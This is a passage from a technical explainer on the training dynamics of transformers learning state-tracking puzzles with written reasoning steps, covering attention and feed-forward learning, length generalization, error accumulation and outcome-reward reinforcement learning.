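The analysis of such recursions is called the tensor power method. The table tracks two inputs with $q=6$ and $\eta=0.1$, in arbitrary units.

| Update | Larger at the start | Smaller at the start | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1.16 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.56 | 1.37 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 13.66 | 1.86 | 7.3 |

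A lead of 11 percent becomes a sevenfold lead in five updates. If growth were proportional to $v$, the ratio would stay at 1.1. In the real network, this rapid growth is brief because the activation function becomes linear once its input passes a certain size, and the error that drives the updates shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the correct answer.

This growth also fixes the order in which the model learns its addition table. If the largest starting response belongs to a neuron for 2 and the pair "+1 applied to 1", that neuron learns the pair first. Once the model gets this case right, no error remains to push any other neuron towards it, and the neuron that learned it is no longer a candidate for the other five pairs that give 2. The largest remaining response grows next, and so on through all 36 pairs. In the proof, the periods of growth do not overlap, and when one response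 starts to grow rapidly, the later ones are still close to their starting size. The order comes entirely from the random starting weights and does not reflect difficulty, since all 36 cases are equally common and equally hard.

A neuron that has learned "+1 applied to 1" has large weights on both +1 and 1. When a puzzle applies +1 to 4, the neuron therefore still gets half of its usual input and raises the score of 2, although the answer is 5. The loss then pushes down the weights on +1 and on 4. The weight on +1 recovers whenever a puzzle applies +1 to 1, but nothing in this neuron raises the weight on 4, so it keeps falling until it cancels the weight on +1. At that point the activation function is flat, so the loss stops pushing the weights down.

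By the end, the neuron's weights on +1 and on 1 are both close to $B$, the ceiling on the output scores, which is proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Its weights on all other operations and values are close to $-B$. Its response is

$$\tfrac12(B+B)=B,\qquad \tfrac12(B-B)=0,\qquad \tfrac12(-B-B)=-B$$

when both parts of the pair match, when one does, and when neither does. Only the first case produces a substantial output, so training has turned the neuron into an AND gate. The proof gets this clean result with some help, including a specially shaped activation function and frozen weights on the slots that don't matter for the value.

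When the operations are permutations of five objects, the model needs only 25 neurons for the 600 pairs of value and operation. For any current value and any answer, 24 permutations map that value to that answer, and a single neuron learns all 24 together. The neuron's weights become much larger on the operations than on the value, which makes the next stage of training harder.

### How attention finds the two clauses

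Yu Huang and colleagues (2025) then freeze the feed-forward layer and train attention on two-step puzzles. They use only the loss on the value, because attention good enough to predict the value is also good enough to predict the name.

Take the second step of the example. The model has just written `b = 2`, and this clause sends out the query. Its fourth slot contains the name b. Attention compares that slot with two slots of every clause in the context, the third and the fourth, using a separate block of learned weights for each. The block $Q_{4,3}$ compares the name with the third slot, where a predicate clause keeps the variable on its right-hand side. The block $Q_{4,4}$ compares it with the fourth slot, where an answer clause keeps its variable. All other blocks stay at zero by assumption. Each clause's attention score therefore comes from a single number:

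| Clause | Name in slot 3 | Name in slot 4 | Weight that sets its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `b = a + 1` | a | blank | $Q_{4,3}[b,a]$ |
| `c = b + 3` | b | blank | $Q_{4,3}[b,b]$ |
| `a = 1` | blank | a | $Q_{4,4}[b,a]$ |
| `b = 2` | blank | b | $Q_{4,4}[b,b]$ |

The step needs the operation from `c = b + 3` and the value from `b = 2`. Large weights on the diagonals of the two blocks, which match each name with itself, are enough to select these clauses. $Q_{4,3}$ then directs attention to the predicate clause, and $Q_{4,4}$ keeps attention on the current answer clause.

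These are also the weights with the strongest gradient. Every puzzle draws its names at random. Whenever b is the current variable, the clauses to retrieve contain b again, so the gradient pushes $Q_{4,3}[b,b]$ and $Q_{4,4}[b,b]$ in the same direction each time. It pushes $Q_{4,3}[b,a]$ only if a happens to be in the same puzzle, which is rare with 1,000 names. But because each name has its own diagonal weight, a name that never occurred in training would keep a weight of zero, and the model could not look it up.

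The two diagonals do not grow at the same time. In the first step of the example, the context holds three clauses, and untrained attention gives a third of its weight to each. The feed-forward layer receives +1, +3 and the value 1 in equal parts. The neuron for "+1 applied to 1" responds with

$$\tfrac13(B-B+B)=\tfrac13B,$$

and the neuron for "+3 applied to 1" gives exactly the same. The correct answer, 2, and the wrong answer, 4, are tied. More attention to `a = 1` would raise both scores, so $Q_{4,4}$ has little to gain. More attention to `b = a + 1` would raise the score of 2 and lower that of 4. As a result $Q_{4,3}$ grows first and opens up a gap between the two diagonals.

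The second step contributes almost no gradient at this point. Its context has four clauses, each with a quarter of the attention, so the positive and negative weights cancel in all four neurons that could respond (those for +1 or +3 applied to 1 or 2). This leaves their inputs near zero, where the activation function is flat.

That changes as $Q_{4,3}$ grows. Suppose attention to `c = b + 3` has reached 0.4, with 0.2 on each of the other three clauses. The neurons for "+3 applied to 2" and "+3 applied to 1" now both respond with $0.2B$. The model attends most to the correct operation but gives the current value and the old one equal attention, so the answers 5 and 4 are tied. Only more attention to `b = 2` can break this tie, and $Q_{4,4}$ starts to grow too. From then on, the second step supplies most of the gradient, and the two diagonals rise together.

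In the last stage, the attention on the two needed clauses has to become balanced, because a high total is not enough. Suppose these clauses together get 95 percent of the attention and the other two share the rest equally. If `c = b + 3` gets 90 percent and `b = 2` only 5 percent, the correct answer, 5, scores $0.90B$ and the wrong answer 4 scores $0.85B$. If the needed clauses get 47.5 percent each, 5 still scores $0.90B$, but 4 scores zero. With $B=10$, softmax makes 5 less than twice as likely as 4 in the first case and about 8,000 times as likely in the second.

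As long as 4 has a high score, the loss produces a strong gradient against it, which makes $Q_{4,4}$ grow faster than $Q_{4,3}$ until the two are almost equal. Both diagonals end up near $C\log d$, where $d$ is the vocabulary size and $C$ a constant, while the other entries stay close to zero. After softmax, each needed clause gets $d^{\,C}$ times as much attention as an irrelevant one. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and $C=\tfrac12$, that is 100 times as much. This ratio determines how many irrelevant clauses the model can tolerate.

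For permutations of five objects, the balance is only approximate, partly because of the lopsided neurons and partly because of distractors. An irrelevant clause doesn't increase the loss if its operation happens to give the correct value, so training does less to move attention away from it.

### Learning both parts at once

Yu Huang and colleagues (2025) fix the order of learning in advance, putting the update rule before retrieval. Forner and colleagues train the two together, so the order in their model results from training.

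In their puzzle, permutation composition, the example becomes `+1, +3, 1`, and the model should continue with 2 and then 5. In a chain of $L$ steps, the operation it needs is always $L$ positions back, which is two positions here. To separate position from content, Forner and colleagues give every token the same vector when computing attention scores. The model also uses rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the score depends only on the distance between them. Attention has to learn the right distance, but it doesn't have to find the current state, because the model receives that directly.

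The transformer has a hand-built logic module instead of an ordinary feed-forward layer. The module holds one learnable matrix $M_a$ for each operation $a$, with a column for each current state and a row for each possible next state. It adds up the matrices, weighted by the attention each operation receives, and the current state's column in the sum gives the scores of the possible next states. If the matrices were perfect but attention were spread evenly over the operations, the example would again end in a tie between 2 and 4.

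At the start, however, the matrices are random. When the answer is 2 and attention is evenly split, gradient descent raises the entry "from 1 to 2" by the same amount in the matrix for +1 and in the matrix for +3, where that entry is wrong. Over many puzzles, each matrix comes to encode its own rule plus a little of every other.

Three numbers summarize the state of training. The first is the average attention on the correct operation,

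$$A=\frac1L\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L}\pi_{i,i-L},$$

where $\pi_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. The other two compare the learned matrices with the correct ones, $M_a^\star$, which contain a 1 for each correct transition and zeros elsewhere:

$$R=\frac1{d_g}\sum_a\frac1N\operatorname{Tr}\big[(M_a^\star)^{\!\top}M_a\big],\qquad
S=\frac1{d_g(d_g-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}\frac1N\operatorname{Tr}\big[(M_a^\star)^{\!\top}M_b\big].$$

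Here $d_g$ is the number of operations and $N$ is the number of states. The trace adds up the learned entries at the places where the correct matrix has a 1. So $R$ is the average strength of the transitions that an operation's matrix should contain, and $S$ is the average strength of those that belong to other operations. Physicists call such summaries order parameters. They replace tens of thousands of weights with a few quantities whose changes one can calculate.

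In the limit of a large model and small steps, and with individual output scores replaced by their averages, Forner and colleagues obtain

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{dR}{d\alpha}&=\eta\,(1-p)\Big(A+\frac{1-A}{d_g}\Big),\\[2pt]
\frac{dS}{d\alpha}&=\eta\,(1-p)\,\frac{1-A}{d_g},\\[2pt]
\frac{dA}{d\alpha}&=\eta\,(1-p)\,\kappa L\,A(1-A)\,(R-S).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\alpha$ is training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\kappa$ collects constants that depend on the position encoding and the starting weights. The averaged scores assign probability $p$ to the correct next state, so the common factor $1-p$ shrinks as the model improves, which slows training.

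Training starts at $R=S=0$ and $A=1/L$. The equation for $A$ contains the factor $R-S$, so attention does not change at first, because when all the matrices are equally wrong, attending to a different operation cannot improve the prediction. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that $R-S$ grows at the rate $\eta(1-p)A$. Uniform attention already puts some weight on the correct operation, so the matrices slowly become different and attention starts to change.

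From then on, each part speeds up the other. The table gives the growth rates of $R$ and $S$ for 32 operations, without the common factor $\eta(1-p)$.

| Attention on the correct operation | Growth of $R$ | Growth of $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.128 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.516 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.903 | 0.003 |

With attention at 0.1, the correct rule grows less than five times as fast as each wrong one. At 0.9 it grows about 290 times as fast. The larger difference between $R$ and $S$ in turn moves attention further towards the correct operation. Early in this process the equations have the approximate solution

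$$A(\alpha)\approx\frac1L\exp\!\Big(\frac{\kappa\,\eta^2\alpha^2}{2}\Big).$$

Because time is squared in the formula, $A$ stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises very steeply. If $A$ takes a time $T$ to double from 0.1 to 0.2, the formula would put it at 1.6 by $2T$. Attention cannot exceed 1, so it must level off before then.

Training therefore first produces a mixture of rules, then attention concentrates on the right distance, and then each rule sharpens rapidly. As the rules sharpen, the matrices keep what they learned from other operations. According to the equations, $S$ never falls. It levels off once attention is nearly perfect, while $R$ keeps rising until what remains from the other operations hardly matters.

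Forner and colleagues compared the equations with 100 simulated training runs from different random seeds, using chains of ten steps, 32 states and 32 randomly chosen permutations. The predicted curves for $A$, $R$ and $S$ closely match the simulation averages. Attention stays near 0.1 for about the first thousand of 20,000 passes through the data, then climbs quickly. The same pattern appears with 24 states and 24 operations.

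The match for attention is partly built in, however, because Forner and colleagues chose the factor $A(1-A)$ to follow the simulated curve, though they calculated its constant from the starting weights. A direct derivation gives $A^2(1-A)^2$ instead, assuming that the remaining attention stays evenly spread over the wrong operations. In the simulations it doesn't, and the squared factor makes attention rise too steeply. The equations for $R$ and $S$ needed no adjustment of their own, but they take $A$ as an input.

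### What depends on the set-up

Several findings apply to only one of the two models. The balance between $Q_{4,3}$ and $Q_{4,4}$ matters because Yu Huang's model must retrieve two things, whereas Forner's is given the current state. AND-like neurons and cancellation arise because an ordinary feed-forward layer receives the operation and the value as separate inputs. A logic module with a matrix for each operation needs neither, and its correct associations simply grow larger than its wrong ones.

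The models also retrieve differently. Yu Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a two-head version of their model on five-step puzzles and then shuffled the predicate clauses. Attention still went to the clauses with the matching variable. Forner's model can retrieve only by distance, which suits its puzzle because the instruction consists entirely of the order of the operations.

Attention learns the same way in Forner's analysis and Yu Huang's. Evenly spread attention mixes the needed operation with irrelevant ones, so the correct answer ties with wrong ones. Attention can break the tie only if the update rule already treats different operations differently. In Forner's equations, the factor $R-S$ represents this condition. In Yu Huang's proof, the trained feed-forward layer meets it, which is why that layer is trained first.

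In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) find the same dependence in a task without chain of thought. Their model has to decide whether a string of any length contains a secret letter, without being told which one. It has one attention weight and one output weight for each letter. When both sets train together, the output weight of the secret letter stands out before its attention weight moves.

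The order of training also provably matters. If the model starts with even attention and takes one gradient step on attention first, no amount of training on the output weights can then solve the task for every possible letter, whatever the step size or starting output weights. The reason is easiest to see when all output weights are equal. The model's output is then the same wherever attention goes, so the gradient for attention is zero. Training only the attention weights or only the output weights also fails. Training works if it takes one step on the output weights, then one on attention, and then trains the output weights further.

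The three stages of the parity proof by Wen and colleagues (2025) come in the same order. The better-supported general claim is that attention can't start learning until the output layer is partly learned. Attention doesn't always finish last, though. Han and Ghoshdastidar also count the work of Ruiquan Huang and colleagues (2025) on even pairs as a case of attention that starts slowly, but in that task attention settles long before the linear layer does.

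Both state-tracking analyses divide up the work in advance, so neither shows a network learning to do so on its own. Yu Huang and colleagues (2025) train the two layers separately and let attention compare only the slots that matter, and Forner and colleagues give each rule a separate place in the logic module. Both show that gradient descent can fill in these parts correctly, and why it does. Yu Huang's attention patterns were recorded only after training had converged, so they don't show whether an unconstrained transformer, trained all at once, would go through the same stages.

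## When does a rule learned on short chains work on long ones?

The update rule is the same however long the chain is. Adding 3 to 2 gives 5 at the hundredth step as well as the second, so a feed-forward layer that has learned this case can keep using it. Finding the right clauses gets harder in longer chains, because attention must pick out the two relevant ones from many more irrelevant ones. Yu Huang and colleagues (2025) prove how far a model trained on very short chains can go before this becomes a problem, and the limit depends on the kind of operation. Separately, errors can accumulate over a long chain.

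### Dilution

Softmax gives each clause a share of attention in proportion to a positive weight, the exponential of its score. Suppose that after training, each of the two needed clauses has a weight of 400 and every irrelevant clause has a weight of 1. At the last step of a five-step chain, the context holds five predicate clauses and five answer clauses, so the two needed clauses get 800/808 of the attention, or 99 percent. At the last step of a 160-step chain, the context holds 320 clauses, and the two needed clauses get 800/1118, or 72 percent. This dilution happens without any change in the network.

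If each needed clause has weight $w$, the share of attention lost at the last step of an $L$-step chain is

$$\frac{2L-2}{2L-2+2w}=\frac{L-1}{L-1+w}.$$

Half the attention is gone when $L$ is just above $w$, so the length a model can handle grows in proportion to $w$.

A model can keep giving right answers while its attention to the needed clauses steadily falls. In the six-value puzzle, the neuron for the correct operation and value has weight $B$ on each of them and $-B$ on everything else. An irrelevant clause matches by chance one time in six, so on average it contributes $-\tfrac23B$ times its share of attention. When the needed clauses get 72 percent of the attention, split equally, the neuron's response is about $0.72B-0.28\times\tfrac23B$, or $0.53B$. Neurons that match only the operation or only the value stay below zero, so the correct answer still scores well above the others.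 The correct neuron's average response falls to zero only when the needed clauses get 40 percent of the attention, which happens at about 600 steps for $w=400$.

### Additions and permutations

The additions in that puzzle form the cyclic group $C_6$. For any two values, exactly one operation leads from the first to the second. For example, only +3 takes 1 to 4, and only +5 takes 4 to 3. Operations with this property are called simply transitive.

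The 120 permutations of five objects, $S_5$, are not simply transitive when the state is the position of a single object, because 24 of them take position 1 to position 4. For example, one swaps 1 and 4 and leaves the rest alone, and another also swaps 2 and 3. $S_5$ would be simply transitive if the state were the full arrangement of all five objects, because exactly one permutation would then lead from any arrangement to any other.

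For simply transitive operations, Yu Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that a model trained only on chains of one and two steps solves all chains up to a length of order $d^{\,c}$, where $d$ is the vocabulary size and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that the theorem doesn't specify. This follows from the formula for dilution, because training makes $w$ grow as a power of $d$. If $c$ were one half, a vocabulary of 10,000 would allow chains of 100 steps and a vocabulary of a million would allow 1,000, up to a constant factor.

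The theorem measures accuracy under teacher forcing, but it also covers rollouts. Until a rollout makes its first mistake, the model is working from correct steps, as in teacher forcing. So the chance of any mistake is at most the number of steps times the average error per step. The theorem shows that this average error is smaller than a power of $1/d$. If it were $1/d^2$ with a vocabulary of $d = 10{,}000$, a 100-step rollout would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake.

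For permutations, the guarantee is much weaker: a model trained up to length $L$ also solves chains of length $2L$. Yu Huang and colleagues say that the model generalizes only by a constant factor, but their theorem doesn't prove that it fails on longer chains. In the proof, the model loses less than 1 percent of its attention to irrelevant clauses, but this share doesn't shrink as the vocabulary grows. If the loss is 1 percent on a two-step chain, $w$ is 99 for any vocabulary size. With simply transitive operations and $w=\sqrt d$, $w$ is almost the same, 100, for a vocabulary of 10,000, but it is 10,000 for a vocabulary of 100 million. The theorems therefore separate the two kinds of operation only as the vocabulary grows without bound, and they don't predict a gap for a model of any particular size.

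The evidence for a gap at ordinary sizes comes from experiments. Yu Huang and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with two attention heads on five-step chains, then tested them on longer chains, where each new step relied on the steps they had already written. A chain counted as solved only if every value in it was right. Accuracy on $C_6$ stayed nearly perfect up to 160 steps, 32 times the training length, but it fell much sooner on $S_5$, the task that a fixed-depth transformer almost certainly can't solve without written steps.

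They also measured attention on chains of 10 and 20 steps, and on both tasks the needed clauses got less attention at 20 steps, as expected from dilution. On $S_5$, attention to the right predicate clause also fell from the start of a chain to its end. Some decline is expected because the model's own answers lengthen the context from 21 clauses to 40 over a 20-step chain. On $C_6$, however, attention to the right predicate clause stayed fairly even.

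Attention to the answer clauses showed the opposite pattern, staying steady on $S_5$ and falling sharply on $C_6$, with no visible effect on $C_6$ accuracy. Yu Huang and colleagues conjecture that success on long chains depends mainly on finding the right predicate clause. Both results fit this conjecture, but two tasks are weak evidence. A direct test would be to restore the lost attention to the predicate clause in the $S_5$ model and see whether its accuracy recovers.

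### Do distractors explain the difference?

Yu Huang and colleagues (2025) attribute the weaker result for permutations mainly to distractors, which are irrelevant clauses whose operation happens to give the correct next value. Suppose the object is at position 1, the needed permutation takes it to 4, and another clause contains a different permutation that also takes 1 to 4. Because the loss doesn't penalize attention to that clause, training can leave attention too spread out for a long chain. They argue that distractors are common with permutations, because 24 permutations take 1 to 4, and rare with additions, because only one addition does.

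But training depends on how often a random clause is a distractor. In $S_5$ the chance is 24/120, or 1/5. In $C_6$ it is 1/6, since the same addition can occur twice in a chain. With $n$ states, the chance is $1/n$ for additions and $(n-1)!/n!=1/n$ for permutations. Distractors are almost equally common in the two experiments, so their frequency cannot explain such a large difference in results.

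Both proofs let $n$ grow with the vocabulary, which makes distractors rarer, but at different rates. For simply transitive operations, $n$ can be anywhere from the order of $\log\log d$ to $\log d$. For permutations, $n$ grows only like $\log\log d/\log\log\log d$, because the number of operations is $n!$ and has to stay small compared with $d$. Distractors can therefore be much rarer with additions than with permutations when $n$ is near the top of the range for additions. But the theorem also holds at the bottom of that range, where there is hardly any difference. Even for a vocabulary of $10^{100}$, ignoring constants, the smallest $n$ is about 5 for additions, and $n$ is about 3 for permutations.

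The other difference is in the weights that the feed-forward layer learns. Each training example gives a neuron one operation and one value, so every update changes the sum of its operation weights and the sum of its value weights by the same amount. A neuron for $S_5$ responds to 24 of the 120 permutations but only one of the five positions. Let $a$ be its weight on each matching permutation and $b$ its weight on the matching position. Half-matches have to cancel, so the weight is $-b$ on every other permutation and $-a$ on every other position. The two sums start out almost equal and must remain so:

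$$24a-96b=b-4a .$$

This makes $a$ about 3.5 times $b$. Since $a+b=2B$, the neuron ends up with a weight of about $1.55B$ on the operation and $0.45B$ on the value. In $C_6$ the same argument gives $a-5b=b-5a$, so both weights equal $B$. The imbalance grows with the number of states. To leading order, the weights in the proof are $2B$ on the operation and $2B/n$ on the value.

Proving that attention ends up balanced is harder when excess attention on the operation and excess attention on the value have unequal effects. The two are equally harmful with additions, but with permutations of five objects, an excess on the operation has about 3.5 times the effect of an equal excess on the value. For these permutations, the proof shows only that the difference between the two shares of attention stays below a small constant.

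This explains the weaker theorem but may not explain the experimental results. The $S_5$ model also has to learn 600 cases rather than 36, and each of its 120 operations appears less often in training. Tracking the full arrangement of the five objects would be a useful control, because it keeps the same 120 operations but makes their action simply transitive, which reduces the chance of a distractor to 1 in 120. The published experiments compare only $C_6$ and $S_5$.

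### Training on the model's own answers

If a model is guaranteed to solve chains twice as long as those it trained on, recursive self-training can be repeated to reach longer and longer chains. In each round, the model's answers on the longer chains become the labels for further training, after which it can label chains twice as long again. Twelve doublings extend the chains from two steps to 8,192. Yu Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that about $\log d$ rounds are enough to solve chains of any length the puzzle allows. The number of variable names limits that length because no name occurs twice in a chain.

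Under the theorem's conditions, this procedure doesn't magnify its own mistakes, because the labels are all correct. Before each round, the model can already solve chains of the doubled length. Doubling the chain at most doubles the share of misplaced attention, say from 1 percent to 2, and the correct answer still has by far the highest score. The labels come from greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring answer. A model that gives the correct value a probability of 0.9 at every step therefore produces perfect labels, whereas random sampling would get one value in ten wrong.

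Retraining then brings the misplaced attention back below 1 percent before the next doubling. Without retraining, a model that misplaces 1 percent of its attention on two-step chains would put only about 5 percent on the needed clauses after ten doublings.

The theorem requires only the first two values in the self-written labels to be right. The input contains all the predicate clauses of the long chain, but the loss counts only the value at the second step. That is enough because the model has to learn to ignore a larger number of clauses, and it uses the same weights at every later step. The feed-forward layer stays frozen with an almost perfect update rule, and training uses averages over unlimited data. Each round ends once the loss falls below a power of $1/d$. Because the output scores grow with $\log d$, a model can reach this point with 99 percent of its attention in the right place,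 so the proof doesn't show what longer training would achieve.

In the experiment, the $S_5$ model received correct answers only for five-step chains. It then trained on its own answers at lengths 10, 20 and 40. The length it could handle increased with each round, and after the third it matched the $C_6$ model up to 160 steps, four times its last training length. Evidently, neither the permutation task nor the architecture prevents long chains. However, the method has no way to catch wrong labels, so the next model would train on any mistakes in the self-written chains as if they were correct.

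### How small errors add up

Even without dilution, the chance of a correct final answer falls roughly as $\rho^L$, where $\rho$ is the accuracy of one step. Forner and colleagues derive the full formula, which also counts chains that return to the correct state by chance after an error. Suppose there are $N$ states and $\rho$ is the same at every step. Let $P_t$ be the chance that the state is correct after $t$ steps.

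A right state stays right with probability $\rho$. A wrong state stays wrong if the model applies the next operation correctly, because a permutation never sends two different states to the same place. The model can return to the correct state only by making another mistake. If all mistakes are equally likely, the chance of landing on the right one of the $N-1$ alternatives is $(1-\rho)/(N-1)$. This gives

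$$P_{t+1}=\rho\,P_t+\frac{1-\rho}{N-1}\,(1-P_t).$$

If $P_t$ equals $1/N$, pure guessing, it stays there. Any advantage over guessing shrinks by the same factor at every step, so starting from $P_0=1$,

$$P_L=\frac1N+\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\Big(\frac{N\rho-1}{N-1}\Big)^{L}.$$

With five states and 99 percent accuracy per step, the factor is 0.9875. After 160 steps, the final answer is right about 31 percent of the time. All 160 steps are right 20 percent of the time, and the other 11 points come from chains that made a mistake but returned to the correct state by chance. Raising the accuracy per step to 99.9 percent raises the accuracy of the final answer to 85 percent.

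Yu Huang's experiments use the stricter measure, which gives no credit for recovering from a mistake. A model needs 99.97 percent accuracy per step to get every step right in 95 percent of 160-step chains. The $C_6$ model's result at that length is near-perfect, so it hardly ever gets a step wrong.

The formula assumes that $\rho$ is the same at every step and for every length. Dilution breaks this assumption, because the model has more clauses to search on longer chains and at later steps. A longer chain therefore has both more steps and a higher error rate per step. Suppose a model is 99.9 percent accurate per step on short chains, but dilution lowers this to 99 percent on chains of 160 steps. Its final accuracy on the long chains is then 31 percent, not the 85 percent that its short-chain performance would suggest.

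### When errors grow and when they shrink

In the rollout formula, a step is either right or wrong. Many outputs can be slightly wrong instead, for example an estimated number or the vectors inside a network. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, study how such errors travel along a chain. They measure how strongly the output at one step responds to a small change in the output of an earlier step. The relevant number is the spectral norm of the Jacobian, the largest factor by which that response can stretch a small error. An early error can reach the end by many routes, so they multiply the factors along each route and add up the results. Call the total $a_{t\to T}$ for an error at step $t$ in a chain of $T$ steps. They prove that

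$$\big|\text{loss in a rollout}-\text{loss with correct steps}\big|\;\le\; C\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}a_{t\to T}\,\varepsilon_t+\text{second-order terms},$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest error the model makes at step $t$ when the earlier steps are correct, and $C$ limits how quickly the loss can change.

If each step depends only on the one before it, errors stay bounded when the factor is below 1 and grow exponentially when it is above 1. At 0.9, the amplified errors from all earlier steps add up to at most nine times the error of a single step. At 1.1, an error grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. If each step depends on all the earlier ones, a factor below 1 no longer guarantees that errors stay bounded. Even with a factor of 0.1 for every pair of steps, the number of routes an error can take grows so fast that the total amplification is about 11 after 50 steps and 1,250 after 100.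 This suggests another problem with dilution, since attention that leaks to old answer clauses gives old errors more routes to the current step.

Li, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned three language models, each with one to two billion parameters, to carry out graph algorithms, such as finding shortest paths, on graphs with ten nodes. As the number of steps rose from one to six, the gap between the two losses grew steeply, and the bound rose with it. But the bound was about eight times the actual gap for the Qwen model and 100,000 to a million times the gap for the Llama and Gemma models. It can therefore help to rank training methods, but it is too loose to predict how many steps a model can take before it fails.

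Errors provably shrink in one case, where a transformer learns to estimate the hidden numbers in a quadratic function and each written step is an improved estimate. If one estimate is slightly off, the next gradient-descent update moves it closer to the right answer. Each update therefore multiplies the error by a factor below 1, and the final error is close to zero. The proof assumes that the first estimate already points in exactly the right direction and has at least three quarters of the right size. A chain of permutations has no such correction, so a wrong position leads to another wrong position, however accurately the model applies the remaining operations. But writing down a discrete answer removes small errors, because the next step receives exactly the correct value if that value has the highest score.

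Li, Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned the Qwen model on eight-variable LEGO puzzles with cyclic operations and with permutations. To limit amplification, they trained it on only a sample of the intermediate steps and rounded its weights to low precision during training. Leaving out steps shortens the routes but makes each remaining step harder, so they had to balance the two. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

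| Training | Cyclic, same length | Cyclic, 10% longer | Permutations, same length | Permutations, 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 66.8 | 55.4 | 48.5 | 31.2 |
| All written steps | 89.2 | 80.0 | 55.8 | 48.8 |
| Sampled steps and rounded weights | 94.1 | 87.2 | 62.2 | 59.1 |

Permutations are harder than cyclic operations here too, but they are already harder at the training length. With all steps written out, accuracy drops by 9 points on the cyclic task and 7 on the permutations when the inputs are longer, so the table doesn't show the difference in length generalization seen in the small transformers. The longer inputs are only 10 percent longer, which is about one more variable. Differences of a few points deserve little weight, because each test set has 200 puzzles and one of the other methods did better on the longer cyclic puzzles than on the shorter ones (82.5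 against 75.4 percent). On the graph algorithms, which were also tested with inputs 20 percent longer, every method fell below 25 percent.

### Does encoding position get in the way?

Yu Huang and colleagues (2025) study a transformer that finds clauses by variable name and has no positional encoding. They suggest that positional encoding is a plausible reason why ordinary transformers fail on longer inputs. A model that learns to favour nearby text, or particular positions, may attend to the wrong place when a longer chain moves the clause it needs. They cite earlier experiments in which models without positional encoding did better on longer inputs, but they don't compare models with and without it themselves.

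The problem could arise in the model that Forner and colleagues study, because that model learns to look back a distance equal to the length of the chain. If it trained on ten-step chains and still looked back ten positions in a 20-step chain, it would start with the eleventh operation instead of the first. But this failure depends on the layout of the puzzle as well as on the encoding. If each operation stood beside the step that uses it, the distance would be the same in chains of any length, and a rule based on distance would carry over to longer chains.

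Removing all positional information causes problems because word order matters within a clause. `b = +a` and `a = +b` contain the same symbols but mean different things. Fixed slots distinguish them in Yu Huang's model. In ordinary text, a network has to work out this local order itself, and Yu Huang and colleagues acknowledge that models without positional encoding often perform worse for this reason. They cite recent work in which adding a small layer that mixes neighbouring tokens substantially increased the number of reasoning steps such models could manage. With this layer, the network finds a clause by the names in it, then uses position to read it.

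A rule learned on short chains can work on a longer one only if training covered every name the longer chain uses. Yu Huang's model has no positional encoding, and its vocabulary has to grow with the longest chain. The theorem for permutations therefore doesn't contradict the TC⁰ limit on length generalization from Kraus and colleagues, which assumes standard positional encodings and a fixed vocabulary.

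## Can reward for the final answer alone teach the steps?

Self-training requires a model that can already solve the longer chains it labels. With an outcome reward, a program checks the final answer and training makes successful rollouts more likely, so nobody has to supply any steps. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and use it mostly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Three theoretical papers from 2026 show that this method can teach a small model every step of a chain if the model already has part of the skill. In two of them, the training set must also contain easy problems.

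### How one reward reaches every step

Let $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes the rollout $\tau$, and let $r(\tau)$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Policy-gradient methods follow the gradient of the average reward $J$:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb E\big[r(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The logarithm of a rollout's probability is a sum over its tokens. In the basic version, REINFORCE, a rewarded rollout therefore makes each of its own tokens more likely, including any mistakes, and a failed one changes nothing. Correct steps can gain on mistakes only on average, over many rollouts. Suppose that at some step the model makes a choice $A$ with probability $P(A)$, whatever came before. The gradient with respect to the score of that choice is

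$$P(\text{reward})\,\big[P(A\mid\text{reward})-P(A)\big].$$

If the right step occurs in 40 percent of all rollouts and 50 percent of the rewarded ones, training makes that step more likely. The size of this effect depends on the share of rollouts rewarded times the gap between the two percentages. That product is close to zero if rewards are rare, or if rewarded rollouts contain the right step about as often as the rest.

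Rare rewards are also a problem for GRPO, the method behind many current reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the average, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight contains a success less than 1 percent of the time.

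A near-random model on a long chain is usually also rewarded for wrong steps that happen to end in the right answer. For example, suppose a chain has ten permutations and 60 possible final states, and the model picks one of the ten permutations at random for each step. It follows the whole chain correctly once in $10^{10}$ rollouts, but it reaches the right final state by luck about once in 60. Only one rewarded rollout in about 170 million is then a correct solution, and the others give almost no information about which steps were right.

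### Walking along two chains

In the two-chain task of Ran-Milo and colleagues, the input lists the arrows of two chains in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point:

```
a1 → a2 → a3 → a4 → a5
b1 → b2 → b3 → b4 → b5        start: a2
```

The right answer is a5. From a2, writing a3 is a forward step, writing a1 is a backward step, and writing any of the b's is a switch step. The model can also jump within a chain, for instance from a2 to a4. The rollout ends as soon as the model writes a5 or b5. Even aimless wandering therefore earns the reward about half the time, so the rewards carry little information.

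Wandering back and forth along the right chain earns the same reward as walking straight to its end, but it can take far longer. On a long chain, a model that steps forward with probability 0.51 and backward with probability 0.49 needs about 500 steps on average to reach an end ten places away.

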